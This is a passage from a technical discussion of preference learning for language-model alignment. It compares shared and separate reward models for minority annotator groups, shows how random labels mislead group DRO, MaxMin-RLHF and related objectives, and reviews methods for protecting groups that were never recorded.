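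Earlier results on shared features keep a term for the small group's own data. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study a new task with $n_2$ examples and $T$ related tasks with $n_1$ examples each. When all the tasks depend on the same $k$ linear features out of $d$, the squared error on the new task is of order

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T} + \frac{k}{n_2}.$$

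Suppose $d$ is 1,000, $k$ is 5, the related tasks have 100,000 examples in total and the new task has 50. The two terms are then 0.05 and 0.10. Learning from the 50 examples alone would give an error of order $d/n_2 = 20$, so sharing helps a lot. But even unlimited data from the related tasks would remove only the 0.05 term. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) similarly concludes that, even with accurate shared features, a new task needs many more examples than there are shared features.

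### What sharing achieved at different minority shares

Mukherjee and colleagues compared shared and separate reward models on two tasks with simulated groups. On film reviews, the majority preferred short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation through guiding questions. Formulas and automatic scorers produced every label, so the labels contained no careless errors.

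The table gives the minority's average score. The figure in brackets is the percentage of prompts on which, by the minority's standard, the policy's response scored higher than that of a policy trained on the groups' true rewards. A policy as good as that one would score higher about half the time.

| Minority share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, shared |
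|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 (21) | 0.69 (25) | 0.24 (20) | 0.31 (30) |
| 5% | 0.63 (25) | 0.69 (26) | 0.14 (5) | 0.29 (25) |
| 10% | 0.65 (28) | 0.71 (32) | 0.19 (11) | 0.29 (29) |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 (31) | 0.28 (25) |
| 20% | 0.67 (24) | 0.72 (31) | 0.30 (32) | 0.27 (23) |
| Policy trained on true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

On film reviews, the model with shared features did better than separate models at every minority share of the labels. Separate models also served the majority poorly. When the minority had 1% of the labels, the majority scored 0.445 with separate models and 0.693 with shared features, according to the longer version of the paper. This is plausible, since training on a bad estimate of one group's reward may help neither group.

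On GSM8K, sharing more than doubled the minority's score at 5%, from 0.14 to 0.29, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This reversal would be expected if sharing replaces sampling error with bias. A separate model's sampling error shrinks as the minority supplies more labels, while the majority continues to influence the shared layer. The reversal appeared on the task where the groups had less in common, which is also consistent with this explanation.

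The results are too inconsistent to settle this. With separate models, the minority scored higher at 1% than at 5%, although it had fewer labels. With shared features, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.27 as its share rose from 1% to 20%. The stated margins are only a few thousandths, so they probably don't include variation between training runs. In the weak run at 5%, separate models gave the majority its highest score on this task, 0.687. The policy may therefore have trained mainly on the majority's reward, which would happen if the algorithm had misidentified the worst-off group.

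Since two shared features can represent any two reward models, the differences must come largely from how training proceeds. Reward training lasted five passes over the film reviews and three over the mathematics data, and during a short run the majority's labels largely shape a shared layer. Mukherjee and colleagues also chose $K$ after comparing results for several values, while MaxMin-RLHF has no such setting.

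The longer version adds a dialogue test with 10,000 examples. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority also cared about harmlessness. Here the majority had the lower score. With a minority of 1%, or about 100 preference pairs, sharing raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a gain for the minority that does not compromise the majority, whose win rate rose from 41% to 43%. By average score, however, sharing hurt the worse-off group, which the objective is meant to help.

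### The price of borrowing from the majority

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pooled and separate reward models as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Pooling introduces bias because people's preferences differ, and separate models have high variance because each learns from less data.

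A simple version of the tradeoff shows who gains from pooling. Suppose a developer estimates the minority's preference rate by mixing its sample rate with the majority's. If $v$ is the sampling variance of the minority's rate and $g$ is the true gap between the groups, and the majority's own sampling error is negligible, the expected squared error is lowest when the majority's rate makes up a share of

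$$\frac{v}{v+g^2}$$

of the mixture. With 50 minority labels and a majority rate of 0.9, the best shares are as follows.

| Minority's true rate | Gap | Best share for the majority's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | About 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | Under 1% |

Borrowing from the majority's labels helps most when the groups nearly agree. When the minority disagrees sharply, even 50 of its own labels are better evidence than any number of the majority's. The developer doesn't know the gap in advance, and a wrong guess can badly skew the estimate. For example, a mixture suited to a minority rate of 0.80 would estimate about 0.37 for a group whose true rate is 0.20.

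Sharing features is a subtler way of borrowing, because groups can still disagree about how much each feature matters. They can even have opposite preferences if the shared features allow it. In Mukherjee and colleagues' formulation, a group's weights cannot be negative, so if the only shared feature related to length rewards short answers, no weights can express a preference for long ones.

A concern that only the minority has is even harder to learn. Suppose some annotators reject answers with tables because their screen readers handle tables badly, and nobody else cares about tables. The majority's labels then contain no information about how much tables matter, so the minority's own 50 labels would be the only evidence. If only a few of those pairs included a table, a shared layer fitted mostly to the majority's choices could leave the feature out, and the minority's estimated reward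 would then reflect only the qualities that the majority also cares about. Park and colleagues get their better sample-size guarantees by assuming that people's preferences are diverse enough to cover every dimension of the shared features, and a dimension that matters to only one tiny group barely meets that condition.

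## How does label noise mislead a worst-group objective?

Label noise raises a group's loss, and a worst-group objective gives high-loss groups more weight, even when no model could lower that loss. Labels are noisy when they don't reflect the annotator's considered judgment, because of error, haste or random choice. Collecting more labels from a group doesn't remove this noise, though it does reduce the sampling error described in the previous section, which arises even when labels are sincere.

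### Three causes of a high loss

Let $L_u^*$ be the lowest loss that a model of the kind in use can reach on group $u$, and $H_u$ the lowest that any predictor at all could reach. The group's loss then splits into three parts:

$$L_u(\theta) = \underbrace{H_u}_{\text{noise or division}} + \underbrace{(L_u^* - H_u)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(L_u(\theta) - L_u^*)}_{\text{neglect}}.$$

The last part is the excess loss. It is the only part that a higher weight can reduce.

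Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each response in every pair. Its loss is then $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ whatever the labels are. One group prefers B four times in five, and a model trained for that group would reach a loss of 0.500. Another group always prefers the answer with correct arithmetic. This model cannot check arithmetic, but a better one could, and would have a loss near zero on that group. A third group picks at random, so no model can do better than 0.693 on its labels. All three groups have the same loss under the current model, so a developer who sees only the losses cannot tell them apart.

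More weight would help the neglected group. It would do little for the group with the arithmetic preference, which needs a more capable model. Upweighting the group with random labels would not help that group and would make the model worse for everyone else.

### A group that labels at random

Suppose the majority supplies 90% of the labels and prefers A at a rate of 0.9, as in the running example, but the other 10% now come from annotators who choose at random. These annotators have little effect on average-loss training. The model fits the pooled rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$, which gives the majority a loss of 0.332, close to its minimum of 0.325, and the random group a loss of 1.058.

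Group DRO gives 0.50. The majority's loss more than doubles, to 0.693, and the random group gains nothing its members wanted, since they expressed no preference. Group DRO gave the same output when the minority sincerely preferred B at a rate of 0.8.

This follows from the earlier rule for groups that lean the same way. To see why the rule holds, suppose every group prefers A at a rate of at least one half, and let $m$ be the lowest rate. A group's loss is $-\log(1-p)$ minus its rate times the log-odds of $p$. When $p \ge 1/2$, the log-odds are at least zero, so a group with a lower rate has a loss at least as high. The group with rate $m$ therefore sets the worst-group loss in this range, and its loss is lowest at $p = m$. When $p < 1/2$, every group's loss exceeds $\log 2$, while the worst-group loss at $p = m$ is at most $\log 2$. The worst-group loss is therefore minimized at $p = m$,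 the rate closest to one half. A group that labels at random has a rate of exactly one half, so including one moves the minimum to $p = 1/2$.

Group sizes do not matter here either, so the output is 0.50 however small the random group is. Fixed weights could reproduce this only by putting all the weight on the random group, because any positive weight on the majority keeps the output above 0.50.

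The usual algorithm approaches this result slowly. With equal starting weights, a step size of 0.01 for the group weights, and a model that keeps up with the changing weights, the output would be about 0.56 after 1,000 steps and 0.51 after 10,000. A developer who stops training early gets a less extreme model because of the stopping time, not because of anyone's preferences.

Having many prompts does not prevent this problem when one group labels at random, although it does when every group holds real preferences. On each prompt, the random group's expected loss is at least $\log 2$, and a group-blind model reaches that minimum only at $p = 1/2$. The worst-group loss therefore reaches its minimum of $\log 2$ only if the model is indifferent on every prompt, including those on which all the careful annotators agree.

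The damage is milder in a group-conditioned model, but the random group still keeps the worst-group loss at 0.693. The objective therefore has the same value for any majority output from 0.50 to about 0.999.

Partly random labels can also mislead the objective. Suppose the small group's careful members also prefer A at a rate of 0.9, but half of the group's labels are random clicks. Its observed rate is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, and group DRO outputs 0.70, although every considered judgment in the dataset comes from people who prefer A at 0.9. The objective is misled because one group is noisier than the others. Noise spread evenly over all groups is less of a problem for the choice of weights.

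### Is the worst-off group the most random one?

MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by reward instead of loss. A theoretical result by Mukherjee and colleagues, whose shared-feature method the previous section described, suggests that it has the same weakness. Given group $u$'s reward $r_u$, the policy that would suit this group best is

$$\nu_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r_u(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

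Their Lemma 3 shows that, under the max-min solution, the group with the lowest average reward is the one whose $\nu_u$ has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities. Annotators who label at random produce a fitted reward gap of zero, so their ideal policy is the starting model. If that model gives A and B equal probability, then by the lemma the random group has the lowest average reward.

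The lemma is false in general. Which group is worst off depends on the arbitrary constants in each group's rewards, as in the earlier discussion of MaxMin-RLHF, but the entropy of a group's ideal policy does not. Suppose the majority's rewards are 0 for A and −2.20 for B, and the random group's are 0 for both. Any policy that sometimes returns B gives the majority a negative average reward and the random group zero, so the majority is worse off, although its ideal policy has almost no entropy. Adding 2.20 to both of the majority's rewards changes neither group's ideal policy, but it makes the random group the worst off.

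The proof, in the longer version of the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, has two gaps. It drops a normalizing term that differs between groups, and it later replaces an average over the trained policy's responses with an average over each group's own ideal responses. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels fix each group's rewards only up to a constant, but they argue that comparisons between groups are well defined because they assume the reward is linear in known features. Both versions of the rewards above satisfy that assumption, since they are linear in two features that mark which response is which, so the assumption does not make the lemma hold.

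The paper's proof that shared features beat separate reward models also assumes that every permitted reward model clearly separates the responses to at least one prompt. This assumption fails as written because the permitted models include one that gives every response a reward of zero, which is the model that random labels would produce. The guaranteed advantage is proportional to that separation, so it shrinks to zero.

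The correct version of the calculation is more useful than the lemma. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_u - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u),$$

where $Z_u$ is the normalizing constant of $\nu_u$. The term $\beta\log Z_u$ is the most that group $u$ could get from any policy, and the other term is how far $\pi$ falls short of that. If the developer minimises the largest shortfall, arbitrary constants cancel. With $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, the policy then returns A about 97% of the time. If each group's rewards are instead centered on zero, plain max-min leaves it at 50%, because the random group's reward is zero whatever the policy does.

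### Subtracting what no model could fix

The same idea can be applied to losses by minimising the largest excess loss, which Słowik and Bottou recommended as one choice of constants. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) developed this into a general method in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* and used a small example to argue against raw losses. One source of data always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 on a coin flip. The learner has to choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both averages, and its loss is the squared error.

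| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the coin flip | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The estimate 0.3 is 0.2 away from both true averages, 0.1 and 0.5. Minimising the highest loss nevertheless selects 0.6, because the loss on the coin flip is at least 0.25 whatever the learner does, and so it determines the highest loss. If the learner could choose any number, minimising the highest loss would give 0.5, the noisy source's average, while minimising the highest excess loss would give 0.3.

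With the random group, equal excess losses require

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{H(0.5) - H(0.9)}{0.9 - 0.5} = \frac{0.693 - 0.325}{0.4} = 0.92,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a preference rate. This gives $p \approx 0.715$, and both groups are then about 0.102 above their minimum. That is far better than 0.50.

But the developer has to know each group's minimum loss, which Agarwal and Zhang obtain by training a separate model on each group. Their algorithm then alternates between fitting one model to the weighted data and raising the weights of groups with a high excess loss. Their theory requires the number of rounds to equal the square of the number of examples, with a complete fit in each round, so 1,000 labels would require a million fits. That is too much computation for a language model, so any practical version has to approximate the algorithm.

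Overfitting is a more serious obstacle. When each pair has a single label, a large network trained on one group can memorize the group's labels and reach a training loss near zero, even if the labels are random. Subtracting a minimum of zero from every group's loss leaves plain group DRO. The developer therefore has to estimate the minimum on labels held out from training, and a small group has few of these. If the estimate for the random group is 0.1 too low, the output drops from 0.715 to 0.66.

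A minimum can also be the wrong standard. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice among three models with the following losses, where $\epsilon$ is very small.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\epsilon$ | $0.5+\epsilon$ |

Minimising excess loss selects the second model. Compared with the third, this model barely lowers Group 1's loss and raises Group 2's by half a point. It is selected because the first model, though useless for Group 2, sets Group 1's baseline at zero loss, perhaps only by overfitting. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the worst-loss rule selects the better model here.

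They also propose dividing each group's excess loss by a factor that is larger for groups with a smaller share of the data. In a big dataset, the factor for a 10% group is three times the factor for a 90% group. Their guarantees assume a bounded loss, which the log loss is not, but we can still calculate the effect of the scaling. With the random group, the output rises from 0.715 to about 0.77. With the sincere minority that prefers B at a rate of 0.8, it rises from 0.56 to about 0.66. The scaling therefore protects the majority whether the minority's labels are noise or sincere disagreement. It also works in the opposite direction to Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size, which adds to a small group's loss.

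### Comparing averages instead of losses

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid the separate fits. They start from the standard fact that a model's expected squared loss on a group equals the average squared distance between its predictions and the true average label, plus the variance of the labels around that average. This variance is the same for every model, so minimising the loss on one group also minimises the distance. But the variance differs between groups, so comparing their losses partly compares their label noise.

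Their objective pits the model $h$ against an opponent that looks for a pattern $f$ in the model's errors:

$$\min_h \max_u \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[2\,(Y - h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2\big].$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. Random variation in $Y$ around its average adds nothing to the expectation, because no function of the input can predict it. The opponent can succeed only if the model is systematically wrong about the group. For a single preference pair, $f$ is a number, the opponent's best choice is $p_u - p$, and the objective becomes the largest $(p_u - p)^2$ across groups. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the model outputs the midpoint, 0.70.

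Hastings and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and a rich enough set of patterns, their objective has the same solutions as minimax regret. In principle it still needs one opponent per group, but they simplify this for neural networks. On simulated data and on CelebA, they report that their method runs faster than minimax regret and performs comparably. Small groups remain difficult for this method too, because a flexible opponent will find accidental patterns in a group with 50 labels.

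Neither method reaches the majority's 0.9, or even the 0.86 of average-loss training. In the next table, the share of random clicks varies in a group that supplies 10% of the labels and whose careful members agree with the majority.

| Random labels in the group | Group's observed rate | Average loss | Equal group weights | Group DRO | Lowest maximum excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
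| 25% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

With this much noise, subtracting the minimum loss does little more than restore equal group weights. Average-loss training does best in every noisy row because it gives the noisy group only a tenth of the weight, while the excess-loss objective gives a group with completely random labels about 46%, no matter how few labels it supplied.

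Random choice between two responses scatters a group's labels and also pulls their average towards one half. Minimax regret and the moment objective both train the model to match a group's average label, so they handle noise that cancels out, such as an instrument that reads too high as often as too low. But if careless clicks lower the rate at which a group's labels favour A from 0.9 to 0.7, both objectives train the model to match 0.7.

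### Discarding the labels with the highest loss

Other methods move the weights the opposite way, on the theory that a label to which the model assigns very low probability is probably wrong. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies a form of robust training that needs no group labels. In its simplest version, this training minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest loss. If that fraction equals the smallest group's share of the data, this average is at least as high as any group's average loss, so lowering it also protects unrecorded groups. But individual wrong labels then affect the objective directly, without first being averaged with the rest of a group.

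Researchers tested how label noise affects robust training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Robust training was less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 examples that an average-loss model fitted worst, robust training became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training was barely affected, but robust training became much worse.

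The flipping experiment is the better evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. In the removal experiment, Zhai and colleagues defined outliers as examples with a high loss, and they say their procedure may discard good examples and keep bad ones.

Their method, DORO, builds this removal into training. It drops a chosen fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, and applies robust training to the rest. They report better accuracy and stability on COMPAS, CelebA and a dataset of online comments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data, because its filter is only a heuristic.

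A more basic objection to filtering out high-loss labels is that it can discard sincere minority feedback. In the original 90/10 example, where the minority sincerely prefers B, average-loss training leaves the model at 0.83 for A, and the labels with the highest loss are the 17% that favor B. Nearly half of these come from the minority. Dropping the worst-fitting tenth of the data would remove 59% of all labels for B and raise the share for A among the rest to 0.92. If the minority labels at random instead, half of its labels favor A, and a loss-based filter would not remove those.

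Dr. DPO applies a similar idea to preference pairs, under a name that suggests the reverse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derive it from distributionally robust optimization and describe it as guarding against worst-case pairs. Their formula, however, searches the datasets near the real one for the dataset on which the model's log-likelihood is highest, which is the most favorable case. The resulting loss is

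$$-\beta' \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(h_i/\beta'), \qquad h_i = \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of pair $i$, and $\beta'$ is a setting. Differentiating shows that each pair's influence on the update is multiplied by a weight proportional to $p_i^{1/\beta'}$. A pair that the model fits badly has a small $p_i$ and therefore a small weight. Group DRO does the opposite, at the level of groups.

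At $p = 0.83$ and $\beta' = 1$, a label for A gets 4.9 times the weight of a label for B. The ratio is about 24 at $\beta' = 0.5$ and 2.2 at $\beta' = 2$. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' advice to use a small $\beta'$ when many pairs may be wrong.

The weights also change where training ends up. If the pooled rate is 0.83, the best output is 0.83 for DPO and 0.96 for Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$. With $\beta' = 1$ or less, Dr. DPO's best output is 1, which means certainty that everyone prefers A. This result is correct if each pair has a better response and every label against it is a mistake. Wu and colleagues define noise as an inferior response ranked above a superior one, and test their method by swapping the two responses in randomly chosen pairs. When the disagreement is sincere, the same formula removes the minority from the result more thoroughly than DPO does.

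In Jian and Yang's tests on emotional texts, Dr. DPO's accuracy for the worst-off group was below that of ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. This only weakly supports the argument above, because Dr. DPO's average accuracy was also lower and the groups were clusters of similar texts.

Readers therefore can't tell much about a method's effect on a minority from the words "distributionally robust" in its name. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term for training a model to perform well across a range of possible preference models, in case users' preferences differ from those in the training data.

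### Using what is known about the noise

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, has a separate limit $\rho_u$ for each group on the fraction of labels that may be reversed. A developer who knows how noisy a group's labels are can use that information to set the limit. But TPO prepares for the worst reversal within the limit, which raises the group's calculated loss, and the worst-group step then gives the group more weight.

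In the group whose labels are half random, half of the random labels agree with a careful judgment anyway. The noise therefore amounts to reversing 25% of the labels, and the accurate setting is $\rho_u = 0.25$. With no limit on the group weights and no perturbation of prompts, the output is the group's observed rate times $1 - \rho_u$, or $0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.525$. Without the setting, it would be 0.70. Using the accurate setting thus moves the model further from 0.9, the rate that all careful annotators share.

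A correction works better than a precaution here. If a fraction $\rho$ of labels is reversed at random, the rate before the reversals is

$$\frac{\text{observed rate} - \rho}{1 - 2\rho} = \frac{0.70 - 0.25}{0.50} = 0.90.$$

The rDPO method corrects the DPO loss for randomly reversed labels. When Jian and Yang tested it on training data with such reversals, it did best, ahead of Dr. DPO and TPO. When they instead reversed the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of reversal and TPO at higher ones. They chose the pairs from the whole dataset without favoring any group, so the tests do not show what happens when one group's labels are noisier than the others'.

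The correction depends on knowing $\rho$, and a wrong value can produce a preference the group doesn't hold. A group whose true preference for A is 0.70 would be estimated at 0.90 if the developer mistook some of its real disagreement for carelessness. If the labels are completely random, $\rho$ is one half, the denominator is zero, and the group's preference can't be recovered.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and attributed most cases to factors such as underspecified prompts and differences over response style. The hate speech annotations that Muhumuza and colleagues studied also suggest that carelessness does not explain most disagreement, so developers should not assume that it does.

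The loss alone does not show whether a group's labels are random or reflect firm preferences. The most direct way to find out is to ask the same people again. Someone who clicks at random repeats their earlier choice about half the time. A group split evenly between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B also chooses A half the time and has the same loss, but its members nearly always repeat their choices. Where each person labels each pair only once, a developer can train a model on part of a group's labels and test it on the rest. If the model clearly beats a coin toss, the labels carry a consistent preference, and the test also gives an estimate of the group's minimum achievable loss, which excess-loss methods need. If the model does no better than a coin toss, the labels may be random, or there may be too few for any model to learn from.

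## What happens to dissenters who belong to no recorded group?

Group weights do not protect dissenters who belong to no recorded group. Training still uses their labels, but it averages them with the labels of everyone else in whatever group the developer has put them in, and those other labels can outweigh theirs.

In the running example, the minority prefers A at an average rate of 0.2. Every member might have that rate, or four-fifths might prefer A at a rate of 0.05 and the other fifth at 0.8 ($0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$). A method that uses only group averages cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second, raising the group's weight harms the dissenting fifth. Their loss rises from 0.503 under average-loss training, which outputs 0.83, to 0.693 under group DRO. A group-conditioned model would output 0.2 for the whole minority, which would raise the dissenting fifth's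 loss to 1.33.

### Do demographic groups capture the disagreement?

How often dissenters belong to no recorded group depends on how similar the members of each recorded group are. The evidence, mostly from people judging harmful language, is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites work that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, but also an analysis of eight datasets in which such attributes explained only a limited part of the variation.

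In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict a person's labels. (The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual does from their group's average.) They trained a language model with a separate output for each of 5,002 annotators who had judged whether comments were toxic. They added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random. Neither the real nor the shuffled groups improved predictions significantly. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones.

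This model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so the result shows only that group information added little beyond those labels. The test also used only one attribute at a time, and it was unlikely to detect an effect among the 23 non-binary annotators, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed the first two limits in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets, with 2,614 annotators in total, and gave it each annotator's age, gender, race and education together. When the model had seen an annotator's other labels in training, these attributes improved its predictions somewhat, and an identity number improved them much more. For new annotators, the attributes added almost nothing to the text alone. The gains for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of attributes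 was unique, so the combination had worked as an identity number. In contrast, *When the Majority is Wrong* had found that demographics improved predictions and identity numbers made them worse than the text alone. It is unclear why the results differ.

Groups based on how people label seem to predict their answers better than demographic groups do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a piece of information about a rater lowers the loss in predicting that rater's answers. Demographics helped little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was informative. The researchers then had a language model describe each rater's values from past ratings and clustered raters by these descriptions. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations and 51% in the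 political survey. Eight clusters did about as well as a separate description for every rater. On hate speech and moral judgments, the clusters kept much less, but still at least 20%.

This favors finding groups in the labels, as MaxMin-RLHF does, over recording them in advance. However, only one of the six datasets contains people's choices between chatbot responses, and its 8,000 ratings were too few for firm conclusions.

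Grouping annotators by a single attribute can also hide opposite tendencies. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that allowed attributes to interact. In a hate speech dataset, no attribute had a clear effect by itself, but age and ideology did in combination. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative, but higher ratings if they were liberal. A developer who grouped these annotators by age alone would average the two tendencies together.

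Maurer and colleagues also randomly split another dataset's annotators into two halves that had similar demographics and had judged the same texts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, which they take as evidence of variation within groups. Part of the mismatch may come from their strict threshold for counting an effect, since a borderline effect can pass in one half and fail in the other by chance.

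A particular small group may still have a distinctive view. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in judgments of sexism, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 6%. Group membership explains little of the variance when the group is small. If the minority in the running example supplied 1% of the labels instead of 10%, group membership would explain only 5% of the variance, although the two preference rates would still differ by 0.7.

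### Why not define more groups?

If age matters only in combination with ideology, a developer could define a group for every combination of attributes, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ groups, so 10,000 annotators would average about ten per group. A sixth attribute with four values would reduce the average to two or three. Real populations are uneven, so many groups would be empty.

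With groups this small, a worst-group objective fits chance variation in the labels. Suppose all 10,000 annotators prefer A at a rate of 0.8 and each gives one label. In about six of the 1,024 groups, a majority would pick B by chance. Group DRO would then train a group-blind model to output 0.5, as if there were a dispute. Even with ten labels from each annotator, the lowest group rate would be only about 0.66, and the model would output that rate.

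### Guarding against every group above a minimum size

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, removed the need to list the groups at all. The developer specifies only $\alpha$, the smallest share of the population that a group to be protected may have. If $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\tau$ a threshold, training solves

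$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\;\; \tau + \kappa\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big]},$$

where $(\ell-\tau)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not, and the constant $\kappa$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Examples with a loss below $\tau$ have no influence, and the squared term emphasizes the highest losses.

A short argument explains why this protects groups that nobody has named. A group's mean loss is at most $\tau$ plus its mean excess over $\tau$. The mean excess is at most the square root of the mean squared excess. And if the group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, its mean squared excess is at most $1/\alpha$ times the population's. So

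$$L_u \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_u\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big]} \;\le\; \tau + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big]}.$$

With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt\alpha$, the objective is therefore an upper bound on the loss of every sufficiently large group. For groups of 10%, $\kappa$ is about 3.2. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a similar bound differently, but their constant is 12.8, which is looser than necessary. This matters less in practice because they suggest tuning $\tau$ directly, and once $\tau$ is fixed, the constant does not affect the trained model.

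In their main experiment, on autocomplete, they trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, with different proportions of African-American English. They then collected 1,000 responses from online workers who each retyped ten tweets with a model's help. In a simulation based on these responses, the new objective raised median satisfaction among minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority lost only a little. The researchers counted workers as minority users if they had been assigned tweets in African-American English, whatever their own dialect. Comments from the workers suggest that they particularly valued correct completions of slang, which the training loss did not specifically reward.

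The method is harder to justify for preference labels, because any large enough set of labels counts as a possible group. Suppose there are no groups and every annotator prefers A at a rate of 0.83. The 17% of labels that favor B would look the same as labels from a hidden group that always prefers B. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the objective guards against that possible group and returns 0.5, as it would if the group existed. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that high-loss examples from noise or an adversary can easily resemble a minority. They leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist such examples.

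### When some memberships are known or can be guessed

Often a developer knows the groups of some people but not others, perhaps because some annotators declined to answer. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, propose Worst-off DRO for this case. It trains against the least favorable way of filling in the missing memberships:

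$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_u\; L_u(\theta;\hat g).$$

Here $\hat g$ assigns every example to a group, and $L_u(\theta;\hat g)$ is the mean loss of group $u$ under that assignment. The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the assignments that agree with the known memberships and keep each group's share close to an estimate. If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{G}$, the objective is at least the true worst-group loss. When memberships are missing at random, $\mathcal{G}$ very probably contains the true assignment. In the algorithm, however, an example can belong partly to several groups.

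Lokhande and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, colored digits, income records and CelebA, using about a tenth of the group labels. The table shows percent accuracy for the smallest group.

| Training | Waterbirds | Digits | Income | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| DRO without group labels | 65 | 10 | 68 | 39 |
| Group DRO on the labeled tenth only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
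| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO with all group labels | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

Worst-off DRO did at least as well as every method that lacked full group labels. On CelebA, however, it closed only 4 points of the 35-point gap between average-loss training and group DRO with all the labels. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues (second row) did worse than average-loss training on two of the four datasets.

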